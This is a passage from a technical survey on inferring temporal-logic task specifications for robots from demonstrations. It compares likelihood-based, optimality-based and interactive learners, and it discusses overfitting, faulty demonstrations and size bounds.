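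In a larger test, the robot slips left with probability 1/32 and gives six demonstrations. One fails because the robot keeps slipping and runs out of time to dry off, but the learner is not told which. The table shows how well each task explains all six demonstrations, measured by the natural logarithm of its likelihood relative to "true".

| Task | Log-likelihood relative to "true" |
|---|---|
| avoid lava | −22 |
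| do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| avoid lava, and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| true | 0 |
| recharge and avoid lava | 4 |
| recharge | 5 |
| recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| all three rules | 27 |

The intended task is the most probable formula, e¹² times more probable than the runner-up, which omits the lava. But "avoid lava" alone is far less probable than "true", although it is more specific and lava did not cause the one failure. This is probably because an agent that cared only about lava and might slip at any moment would keep well away from it. A model that predicts how the agent moves, and not only whether it succeeds, therefore need not give the more specific formula a higher probability.

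Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored eight tasks that they had chosen themselves. They leave open how to search for candidates and how to set the initial probabilities, which they consider essential to avoid overfitting. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, address both problems by minimizing

size + θ × surprise,

where the surprise is the negative logarithm of the demonstrations' probability and θ sets its weight. This has the same form as the score for the four-step robot. They search among finite automata by looking for the point where the demonstrator's behaviour is most puzzling. Suppose the current guess is "recharge and avoid lava", and the demonstrator, after slipping into the water, makes a detour to a drying tile. Under that guess, the demonstrator should have gone straight to the recharging tile. The learner marks the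 direct route as a failure, looks for a small automaton that rejects it, and repeats.

Given one incomplete demonstration and the knowledge that the task involves recharging and avoiding lava, the method found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. Given two complete demonstrations and no such knowledge, it also learned the drying rule. Parts of both automata differed from the intended one where the grid and the time limit made the difference undetectable.

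### One bit for each clause

Shah and colleagues do not model the environment. Their candidate formulas are conjunctions of safety conditions, subtasks and ordering rules. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of true and false, and they assume that a run unrelated to the task is equally likely to produce any of them. Only one combination makes every clause true, so the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the formula is proportional to 2ᴺ. They first published the method in 2018, for learning from successful demonstrations only.

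Each clause thus adds exactly one bit of support per demonstration. For the four-step robot, adding F g to G ¬h contributes one bit instead of 0.09, so three demonstrations offset the penalty for the three added nodes. But F n, which the demonstrations satisfy only by coincidence, also contributes one bit. The method cannot distinguish a demanding clause from one that almost any run would satisfy.

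Shah and colleagues tested the size principle by comparing this likelihood with one that is equal for every formula that fits a demonstration. In simulated runs, an agent visited four points in a fixed order while avoiding threats. The version based on the size principle inferred formulas closer to the complete task. The other gave more probability to simple, uninformative formulas that all the demonstrations satisfied, as expected when only the prior distinguishes between formulas that fit.

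Before seeing any demonstrations, Shah and colleagues' model includes each possible safety condition and subtask with probability 0.8, so strict formulas start out more probable. They also tried several initial distributions over the ordering rules. In one simulated task, the model recovered the exact rules given enough demonstrations when it started with a distribution over separate chains of subtasks, but still failed after 30 when it started with one that favours longer chains.

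They then recorded 71 demonstrations by six people setting a dinner table. The real rules were to keep one's wrists away from the centrepiece, place every required item, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With all 71 demonstrations and the distribution that favours longer chains, the most probable formula also required placing the fork before the spoon. Only four demonstrations had broken this supposed rule. In the model, one demonstration that violates a formula cancels four that satisfy it, so by that reckoning the four exceptions cancel only 16 of the 67 demonstrations that followed the rule.

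A teacher who is still present can correct such errors. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), Shah, Wadhwania and Shah warn that learning from demonstrations alone can constrain a robot too much. Their robot performs the run whose acceptability it is least sure of and asks the teacher to judge it. In a study where people taught a robot to set a table, the learned rules had an average similarity of 0.86 to the real ones, where 1 means identical.

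### What a purposeful agent would have done

A random agent is a poor comparison for a demonstrator with a clear goal. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner already knows the demonstrator's goal and only has to find the prohibitions. The learner predicts how someone with that goal would behave if nothing were forbidden. A prohibition that rules out a share r of this predicted behaviour, but none of the demonstrations, multiplies the probability of each demonstration by 1/(1 − r). The best prohibition is therefore the one that rules out the largest share of predicted behaviour without ruling out any demonstration.

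Suppose the robot starts next to a hazard, and an agent that wants only to reach the goal would take the shortcut through the hazard nine times out of ten. A demonstration in which the robot goes around it then gives log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of evidence for G ¬h, and two such demonstrations outweigh the four nodes that this clause adds to F g. A demonstration such as gnnn, in which the robot starts at the goal, gives far less evidence, because an agent already there has little reason to enter the hazard.

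Without limits on the prohibitions, forbidding every state and action absent from the demonstrations would fit them best. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one simple prohibition at a time and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a threshold. In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, their program found the prohibitions that affected behaviour. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and demonstrators would rarely have made that move anyway. With few demonstrations or a low threshold, it also inferred prohibitions that did not exist. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, the program detected the obstacle but also forbade three squares outside it.

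### Cheaper paths as evidence

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, make a stronger assumption and learn whole formulas. They assume that the demonstrator performs the task at nearly the lowest possible cost, for instance over nearly the shortest path. The demonstration may cost at most 1 + δ times the optimum, where the learner knows δ or estimates it from repeated demonstrations. Any feasible run that costs less than

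(cost of the demonstration) / (1 + δ)

must then violate the task. If it were allowed, the optimum would be at most that low, and the demonstration would be too expensive.

The learner proposes a formula that the demonstrations satisfy and searches for a run that satisfies the formula at less than this cost. If it finds one, it records that run as a failure and proposes another formula. It starts with formulas of one node and moves to larger formulas only when it has none of the current size left. Like Neider and Gavran, Chou and colleagues count a repeated subformula once when measuring size. Under their assumptions, the learner returns the shortest formula that passes this test, if there is one.

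Learners that search for a most specific formula also list invented failures, but only to advance the search, and the teacher might accept those runs. Here, each listed run is a real failure if the assumption about cost holds. The learner can then safely prefer short formulas again, because the failures rule out the formula "true", which accepts every run.

Suppose that the robot's moves never fail and each costs 1. The demonstration nnng goes around the hazard in three moves, but the run nhgg goes through it and reaches the goal in two. If the teacher is at most a fraction δ worse than optimal, any run that satisfies the task must cost at least 3/(1 + δ). When δ is less than 0.5, this bound is more than 2, so nhgg must violate the task. Because nhgg satisfies F g, the learner rejects F g after one demonstration. If the teacher might be 50% worse than optimal, nhgg might satisfy the task,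 and the learner can't reject F g.

Chou and colleagues also show that what the learner can rule out depends on how close to optimal it assumes the demonstrator is. If it assumes only that the demonstrator's high-level plan is acceptable, formulas that are always true remain consistent with the demonstrations. An intermediate assumption, spec-optimality, is that the demonstrator does not visit or avoid a region when doing so raises the cost and the task does not require it. Assuming full optimality excludes more formulas but still leaves some undecided. In one of their examples, the task is to visit region 1 and then region 2. The demonstrator visits both, so the learner can reject "visit either one", which would have had a lower cost. But in that layout, the lowest-cost way to visit both also follows the required order, so the learner cannot tell that the order matters. It needs a second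 demonstration in which following the order raises the cost.

The method also learns the shapes of the regions from how a path bends around them. Chou and colleagues applied it to a robot arm and a quadrotor, but the guarantee does not hold for such machines, because the search for runs better than the demonstration starts from a simplified model of the motion and may miss some. If it misses one, the learner is left with a formula that is too weak.

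### Habits, chosen examples and wrong models

The near-optimality assumption fails on one of the robot's demonstrations. In gnnn the robot starts at the goal and leaves, which takes at least one move. Staying would have taken none, so by the rule of Chou and colleagues gggg must violate the task, however large δ is. The intended task allows gggg, so the learner would reject the correct formula. If the teacher moved the robot away out of habit, or to clear the space for someone else, the learner would wrongly treat leaving as a requirement of the task.

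Methods with a random baseline make the same mistake more gradually. Suppose half of the random runs that perform the intended task have only one step at the goal. If the teacher always leaves the goal after one step, each demonstration doubles the odds the learner gives the one-visit formula over the intended task. The two are equally probable after three demonstrations, and each further one from the same teacher doubles the odds again. After 20, the learner considers the one-visit formula 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times as probable as the intended task.

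Part of the problem is that these calculations treat demonstrations as independent. Six people produced the 71 dinner-table runs, so one person's habit may appear in a dozen runs and count as a dozen independent pieces of evidence. A strict learner would rule out the habit as a requirement after a single run that breaks it, such as nggn. A learner that tolerates errors may dismiss that run as a mistake, as the dinner-table learner in effect did with the four demonstrations that broke the fork-and-spoon rule.

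Teachers may also choose their examples. A teacher who doesn't mind hazards and wants the learner to understand this has a reason to show a run that includes one, such as hgnn. The learner could then conclude more from the absence of hazards than random sampling would justify. If the teacher shows only the tidiest way of doing the task, the learner has a reason to conclude less. The same three runs therefore support different formulas in the two cases. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, and later Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, leave to future work the question of which demonstrations a teacher should give under their models.

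Finally, the learner's model of the environment may be wrong. Suppose a fence the learner doesn't know about keeps the robot out of the hazard in 99% of random runs, while the learner believes that only 20% avoid it. Each demonstration then appears to give G ¬h 2.3 bits of support, and after two the learner adds the clause to F g. With the correct model, each would give about 0.014 bits, and the learner would need 276 demonstrations to outweigh the penalty for four extra nodes. Scobee and Sastry's prohibitions include physical limits as well as rules. A car that never accelerates hard may have a weak engine or a cautious driver, and their method infers the same prohibition in both cases.

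Even a correct model of the demonstrator does not help if the rule has no effect on the demonstrator's behaviour in the training environment. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and their colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. If two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour in an environment, the learner needs strong initial preferences or other information to tell them apart. For example, a robot taught in a building without hazards gets no evidence about G ¬h, however well its teacher fits the assumptions.

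## What is lost when the most specific formula memorizes the demonstrations?

A learner can still apply the subset principle without assumptions about its teacher or limits on its candidate formulas, but it then returns a formula that lists the demonstrations. If every demonstration is sound, this formula never accepts a bad run, but it also rejects most good runs.

### Writing the list as a formula

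To describe gnnn exactly, the learner writes

g ∧ X(n ∧ X(n ∧ X n)),

which has four labels, three ∧ and three X, or 10 nodes. The descriptions of ngnn and nnng also have 10 nodes each, and two ∨ join the three into a formula of 32 nodes. In general a run of L steps takes 3L − 2 nodes, so m different demonstrations of that length take m(3L − 1) − 1. Ten thousand different ten-step runs, as many as Roy and colleagues generated for each of their patterns, would take 289,999 nodes. The intended task, F g ∧ G ¬h, has six nodes however many runs the teacher shows.

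The 32-node formula fixes only the first four labels, so it accepts longer runs such as gnnnh, which ends in the hazard. Adding ¬X true to each description restricts the formula to four-step runs and increases its size to 44 nodes. A shorter formula can also memorize the demonstrations. The 13-node formula n U (g ∧ ¬X F ¬n) ∧ X X n requires exactly one visit to the goal and an n at the third step. Among four-step runs, it accepts only the three demonstrations.

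| Formula | Size | Four-step runs accepted | Five-step runs accepted | Five-step runs accepted that enter the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended task | 6 | 15 | 31 | 0 |
| One visit to the goal | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| One visit, and n at the third step | 13 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| List of beginnings | 32 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| List of complete runs | 44 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The 13-node formula and both lists reject nngn, in which the robot reaches the goal at the third step and never meets the hazard. A monitor that used any of them would raise an alarm on 12 of the 15 acceptable four-step runs.

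### Planning with a list

Watanabe and colleagues point out that people often demonstrate a task in one setting and want the robot to perform it in another. A list of runs transfers badly. If the goal in the new building is four moves from the start, the robot needs a fifth step, so no run satisfies either list, although the robot could easily reach the goal and avoid the hazard. If the goal is two moves away, going straight there produces nngn, which the formula forbids, so the robot has to wait needlessly outside for one step and arrive at the fourth.

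The loss is larger when moves can fail. Suppose the goal is one move away, there is no hazard nearby, and each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot where it is, while waiting always works. Under the intended task, the robot can try three times, so it succeeds with probability 0.999. Under the list, it must either arrive at the second step and leave immediately, or arrive exactly at the fourth. Its best chance of success is then 0.9, because every permitted run depends on one move working at a particular step.

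The one-visit formula also gives 0.9. It has nine nodes, applies to runs of any length, and might look like a sensible rule to an engineer. But it requires the robot to leave the goal, only because the robot never happened to stay there in the demonstrations.

A learned formula can require accidental features of the demonstrations even when the data include a failure. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. In the good trace the robot visits A and then stays in B, and in the bad one it goes from B into R and never leaves. A learner may return A ∧ X(G B), which requires the robot to start in A and then remain in B forever, although the developer only wanted it not to get stuck in R.

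An unsatisfiable formula is unsafe as a reward for reinforcement learning. Every policy scores 0, including one that drives through the hazard, so the reward gives the robot no more guidance than the formula "true", under which every policy scores 1. With a planner, an over-strict formula is usually a safe mistake, because the planner reports that no plan exists and an engineer can investigate.

### The size bound as a dial

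By bounding formula size, the user can choose how close the learned formula may come to just listing the demonstrations. The table shows the effect on the four-step robot when the demonstrations are gnnn, ngnn and nnng and the learner always finds a most specific formula.

| Size bound | What the learner can return |
|---|---|
| 2 | ¬h, F g or F n |
| 3 | G ¬h, X X n, n U g or g U n |
| 6 to 8 | possibly the intended task, depending on the search |
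| 9 to 12 | not the intended task, because the one-visit formula is stricter and also fits |
| 13 or more | only a formula that accepts exactly the demonstrations |

Only three settings of the bound give the learner any chance of finding the intended task, and those settings change as data arrive. If the teacher adds nggn, the one-visit formula no longer fits, but F g ∧ G ¬h ∧ F n also has nine nodes and is stricter than the intended task. With a bound of nine, the learner therefore can't choose the intended task until the teacher shows gggg. With no bound, it finds the intended task only after seeing all 15 acceptable runs. It would need to see 1,023 for ten-step runs and more than a million for twenty-step runs.

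In most of machine learning, a user would choose such a setting by testing the result on held-back examples. Here, held-back successes can show that a setting is too strict but not that it is too loose. A learner with a high bound that sees only gnnn and ngnn will return a formula that rejects nnng, so a held-back nnng would show that the setting is too strict. The formula "true" accepts every held-back success, so a user who relied on this test alone would have no reason to prefer a stricter formula.

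Scores that reward specificity and penalize each node in a formula discourage memorizing, but the penalty per node is adjustable, and the demonstrations don't determine it either. With a bound of 10, Roy and colleagues' two learners still overgeneralized on seven and nine of the 12 patterns.

### What happens when researchers turn the dial

Lutz, Wittbold and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection via Discrete Optimization*, varied the size of an automaton directly. Their learner receives unlabelled sequences, most of them normal, and builds an automaton that accepts the anomalies, whereas a specification learner would accept the normal sequences. The user sets the number of states and a minimum number of anomalies, and the learner finds an automaton of that size that accepts as few sequences as possible while meeting the minimum. A one-state automaton can only accept everything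 or nothing. An automaton with a separate state for every prefix of every sequence can pick out any subset of the data, but Lutz and colleagues warn that it generalizes poorly.

They tested sizes from two to ten states on plans for seven household goals, adding one plan for a different goal for every nine correct ones. Size hardly affected accuracy for three goals. For the other four, accuracy dropped markedly at some sizes, which they interpret as possible overfitting. They recommend two states, which worked well for every goal except one, where no size did well.

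This is some evidence that a small bound is a good default, at least when a simple pattern separates the sequences. But Lutz and colleagues could see the drops only because they knew which test sequences were anomalies. Accuracy also became unreliable when they loosened the estimated share of anomalies by up to five percentage points, and for one goal it fluctuated. Someone with only successful demonstrations doesn't have these labels or know the share of anomalies.

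*DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) uses a different parameter, a sequence length l, to control how closely the result copies the record. The program helps a reinforcement learner in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must do many things in order before scoring. It records the sequence of objects the agent touches and finds the smallest automaton that fits. Automata built from positive examples alone tend to accept too much, so the program also rules out every sequence of l consecutive labels that does not appear in the record. A larger l gives a more exact copy but takes longer to compute. Hasanbeig and colleagues chose l = 2 as the best fit for their setting.

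For the four-step robot, l = 2 would rule out gg and so forbid staying at the goal. With l = 4, the length of a whole run, the only four-step runs allowed would be the demonstrations. DeepSynth can probably tolerate an imperfect setting better than a specification learner can, because the agent still earns a higher game score for the right behaviour and DeepSynth rebuilds the automaton whenever the agent meets a new object.

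Users can also limit generalization by stating something they know about the task. Watanabe and colleagues adapt state-merging algorithms, which start from an automaton that reproduces the demonstrations and combine states that seem equivalent, making it accept more runs. The user supplies a separate safety formula, and the program enforces it throughout the merging, so the learned automaton never accepts an unsafe run. If the robot's user supplied G ¬h, the loosest possible result would accept 16 four-step runs, and only one of them, nnnn, would be a failure. Merging too much would then be a much smaller mistake. However, the user has to know the safety rule, and the learner needs a label for the hazard.

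Zhang and colleagues' tool, ATLAS, lets the user constrain the form of the formula. In their example, an analyst studies a program in which two processes share a resource. An existing learner may learn only that the first process starts at its first instruction. Every run of the program starts there, so more traces would not change the answer. The analyst can instead ask for a formula G φ in which φ has no temporal operators and mentions the use of the resource as often as possible. ATLAS then finds that the two processes never use the resource at the same time. The tool is mainly intended for experts in formal specification and tool builders, since writing such constraints takes much the same skill as writing the formula.

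### Which mistake is easier to correct?

The argument for erring on the strict side is that a later successful demonstration can refute a formula that is too strict but never one that is too weak. A learner unsure which of two nested formulas is right can choose the stricter one and wait for a correction.

A learner needs new evidence to correct a formula that is too narrow. Children can start with a narrow grammar because they keep hearing other people speak. A robot that has left its teacher sees mostly its own runs, which it plans to satisfy the formula it already has. Under the one-visit formula, it leaves the goal after one step every time, so it never produces nggn on purpose. If its owner saves these runs as further successes, a learner that weighs evidence by probability will grow more confident in the one-visit formula, although the robot has only been repeating its own mistake.

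Slips can help a little. If the robot tries to leave the goal and the move fails, the resulting run may be nggn. This run violates the formula, so it can lead to a correction only if a person looks at it and judges it acceptable.

A robot with a weak formula, by contrast, exposes the formula's flaws when it acts under supervision. If it was trained on F g, it drives through the hazard as soon as that is the best route, and anyone who sees and reports this gives the learner the example of failure it lacked. A strict formula can stay in use indefinitely unless it makes some task impossible.

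The remaining argument for strictness is that correcting a weak formula can do harm, because the robot has to enter the hazard before anyone can report it. In Watanabe and colleagues' underwater mission, this would mean damaging part of a coral reef. Where a violation does little harm and someone is watching, a weak formula may well be the less harmful mistake. The subset principle does not account for either condition.

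### One bad demonstration

The claim that a later success will correct an overly strict formula also assumes that every demonstration really is a success. If a sensor fault records ngnn as hgnn, the learned language permanently widens to include hgnn, which rules out the intended task. Of the four most specific formulas with at most three nodes, G ¬h, n U g and g U n also reject hgnn. Only X X n remains, and it describes a coincidence.

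A faulty demonstration does less harm to a learner that lists its demonstrations than to one that generalizes. The first adds one bad run to its list, whereas a learner that falls back to F g accepts all 50 four-step runs that reach the goal and enter the hazard. Larger sets are more likely to include a faulty demonstration. If 1% of demonstrations are faulty, a set of 100 contains at least one with probability 63%, and a set of 300 with probability 95%.

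The usual remedy, which Neider and Roy describe for data that include failures, is to let the formula misclassify a small share of the examples. This fits poorly with the subset principle. A learner that prefers specific formulas and may ignore some demonstrations gains the most specificity by ignoring those that widen the language most, including valid ones that correct a formula that is too narrow. For example, if the learner sees gnnn, ngnn, nnng and nggn and may ignore one in four, it can discard nggn and return to the one-visit formula.

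In July 2026, Fahim and colleagues proposed treating the recorded trace as uncertain. Their method groups each recorded trace with every trace that differs from it in at most k statements, then looks for the smallest formula that fits at least one trace in each group. The user sets the share of groups that may fail this condition. For the four-step robot, if a group contains every trace that differs from the recorded one in at most one label, the group of hgnn includes ngnn, so a fault of this kind no longer rules out the intended task.

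With only successful demonstrations and a preference for specific formulas, the same tolerance would lead the learner to conclude that the robot must never reach the goal. The trace nnnn differs from each of the three demonstrations in one label, so the two-node formula G n, which accepts nnnn and no other four-step run, fits all three groups. Fahim and colleagues also use failed traces and do not look for a most specific formula.

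Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary, and so far they are modest. In one test, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. They altered the traces in four ways, and for three of these the method returned G(AC → Occ), meaning that the air conditioning is on only when someone is in the room. This reverses the direction of the rule and leaves out the temperature. In a second test with six common patterns, the method recovered part of the true formula in five, by their own count. None of the ten learned formulas matched the true one. For "never x₀", the method learned the much weaker "not x₀ at the first step". An older learner that ignores this kind of uncertainty did worse, often losing the temporal structure, though it did better when they also told it which statements the formula must mention.

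### The price of asking

Much of this trouble disappears if someone can answer the learner's questions. For example, three questions are enough for the robot's learner to choose among the six formulas "true", F g, G ¬h, the intended task, the one-visit formula and the memorizing formula.

| Is this run acceptable? | Teacher's answer | Formulas eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| hgnn | no | "true", F g |
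| nnnn | no | "true", G ¬h |
| nggn | yes | one visit, memorizing formula |

The teacher judges only a description of the run, so asking about hgnn doesn't require driving a robot into a hazard. Asking about nnnn decides between the intended task and G ¬h immediately, whereas under the size principle, with a penalty of one bit per node, the intended task overtook G ¬h only at the 33rd demonstration.

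Roy and Huang (November 2026) automated this kind of questioning. Their learner starts with ten labelled traces and lists every formula within a size limit that agrees with the labels. It takes the smallest as its current guess and asks about a trace on which the guess and another candidate disagree. The answer rules out at least one of the two. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the other candidate without asking. It stops when no remaining candidate can be distinguished from its guess.

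In tests with a simulated teacher, the learner found all 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, it could ask about any sequence of labels, which Roy and Huang call free traces. For the other 16, which belonged to four standard test environments, it could ask only about runs that are possible in the environment. Beyond the initial ten traces, the learner needed an average of 6.2 questions for free traces and 2.5 in the environments, even though as many as 5.1 million formulas were under consideration. For free traces, the average total, including the initial ten, rose with the size of the target formula, from 10.6 labelled traces at size 2 to 20.9 at size 7. Size is measured in nodes, and a negated statement such as ¬h counts as one.

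Despite the low number in the environments, the learner cannot distinguish the target from other formulas that hold on the same runs in its environment. In the Taxi environment, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" hold on exactly the same runs, because a passenger must be picked up before being delivered. F g and the intended task would also hold on the same runs in a building without hazards, but a robot that moved to another building might need to distinguish them.

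The choice of questions strongly affects whether the learner finds the right formula. In another version, the learner compared its guess with only three rivals in each round and stopped when none of them led to a question. It asked somewhat fewer questions but sometimes ended on a wrong formula. Roy and Huang tested these wrong formulas on random runs labelled by the teacher. For free traces, 60 random runs exposed all 44 errors. In the environments, 60 runs exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 runs exposed 21. The undetected formulas disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs, so they may do little harm in that environment, but a learner that relies on random runs for correction could need a large number of them.

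The teacher can also give hints. In a simple hint, the teacher identifies the kind of error in the current guess, for example that something required is missing or that events come in the wrong order. In a more detailed hint, the teacher states a requirement, such as that a delivery must follow every pickup. When the learner used correct simple hints to restrict its search, it needed 10% fewer labelled traces for free traces and 16% fewer in the environments. When it used wrong hints this way, the share of runs that found the target fell to between 54% and 74%. Wrong hints never prevented success when they affected only the order in which the learner compared rivals.

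Asking a teacher questions also changes the effect of the size bound. When the learner sees only successes, raising the bound moves it towards memorizing them. When a teacher accepts some runs and rejects others, the learner can correct its formula in either direction, so a larger bound takes more time and perhaps more questions but doesn't push the learner towards a stricter formula. Roy and Huang set the bound one node above the true size, which a real user would not know, and they list this as a limitation. In one run with a target of size 7, raising the bound by one more node produced 31 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

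Their simulated teacher was always available and never wrong. They leave a study with real users and unreliable answers to future work. One wrong answer would permanently eliminate the right formula, just as one faulty demonstration does.
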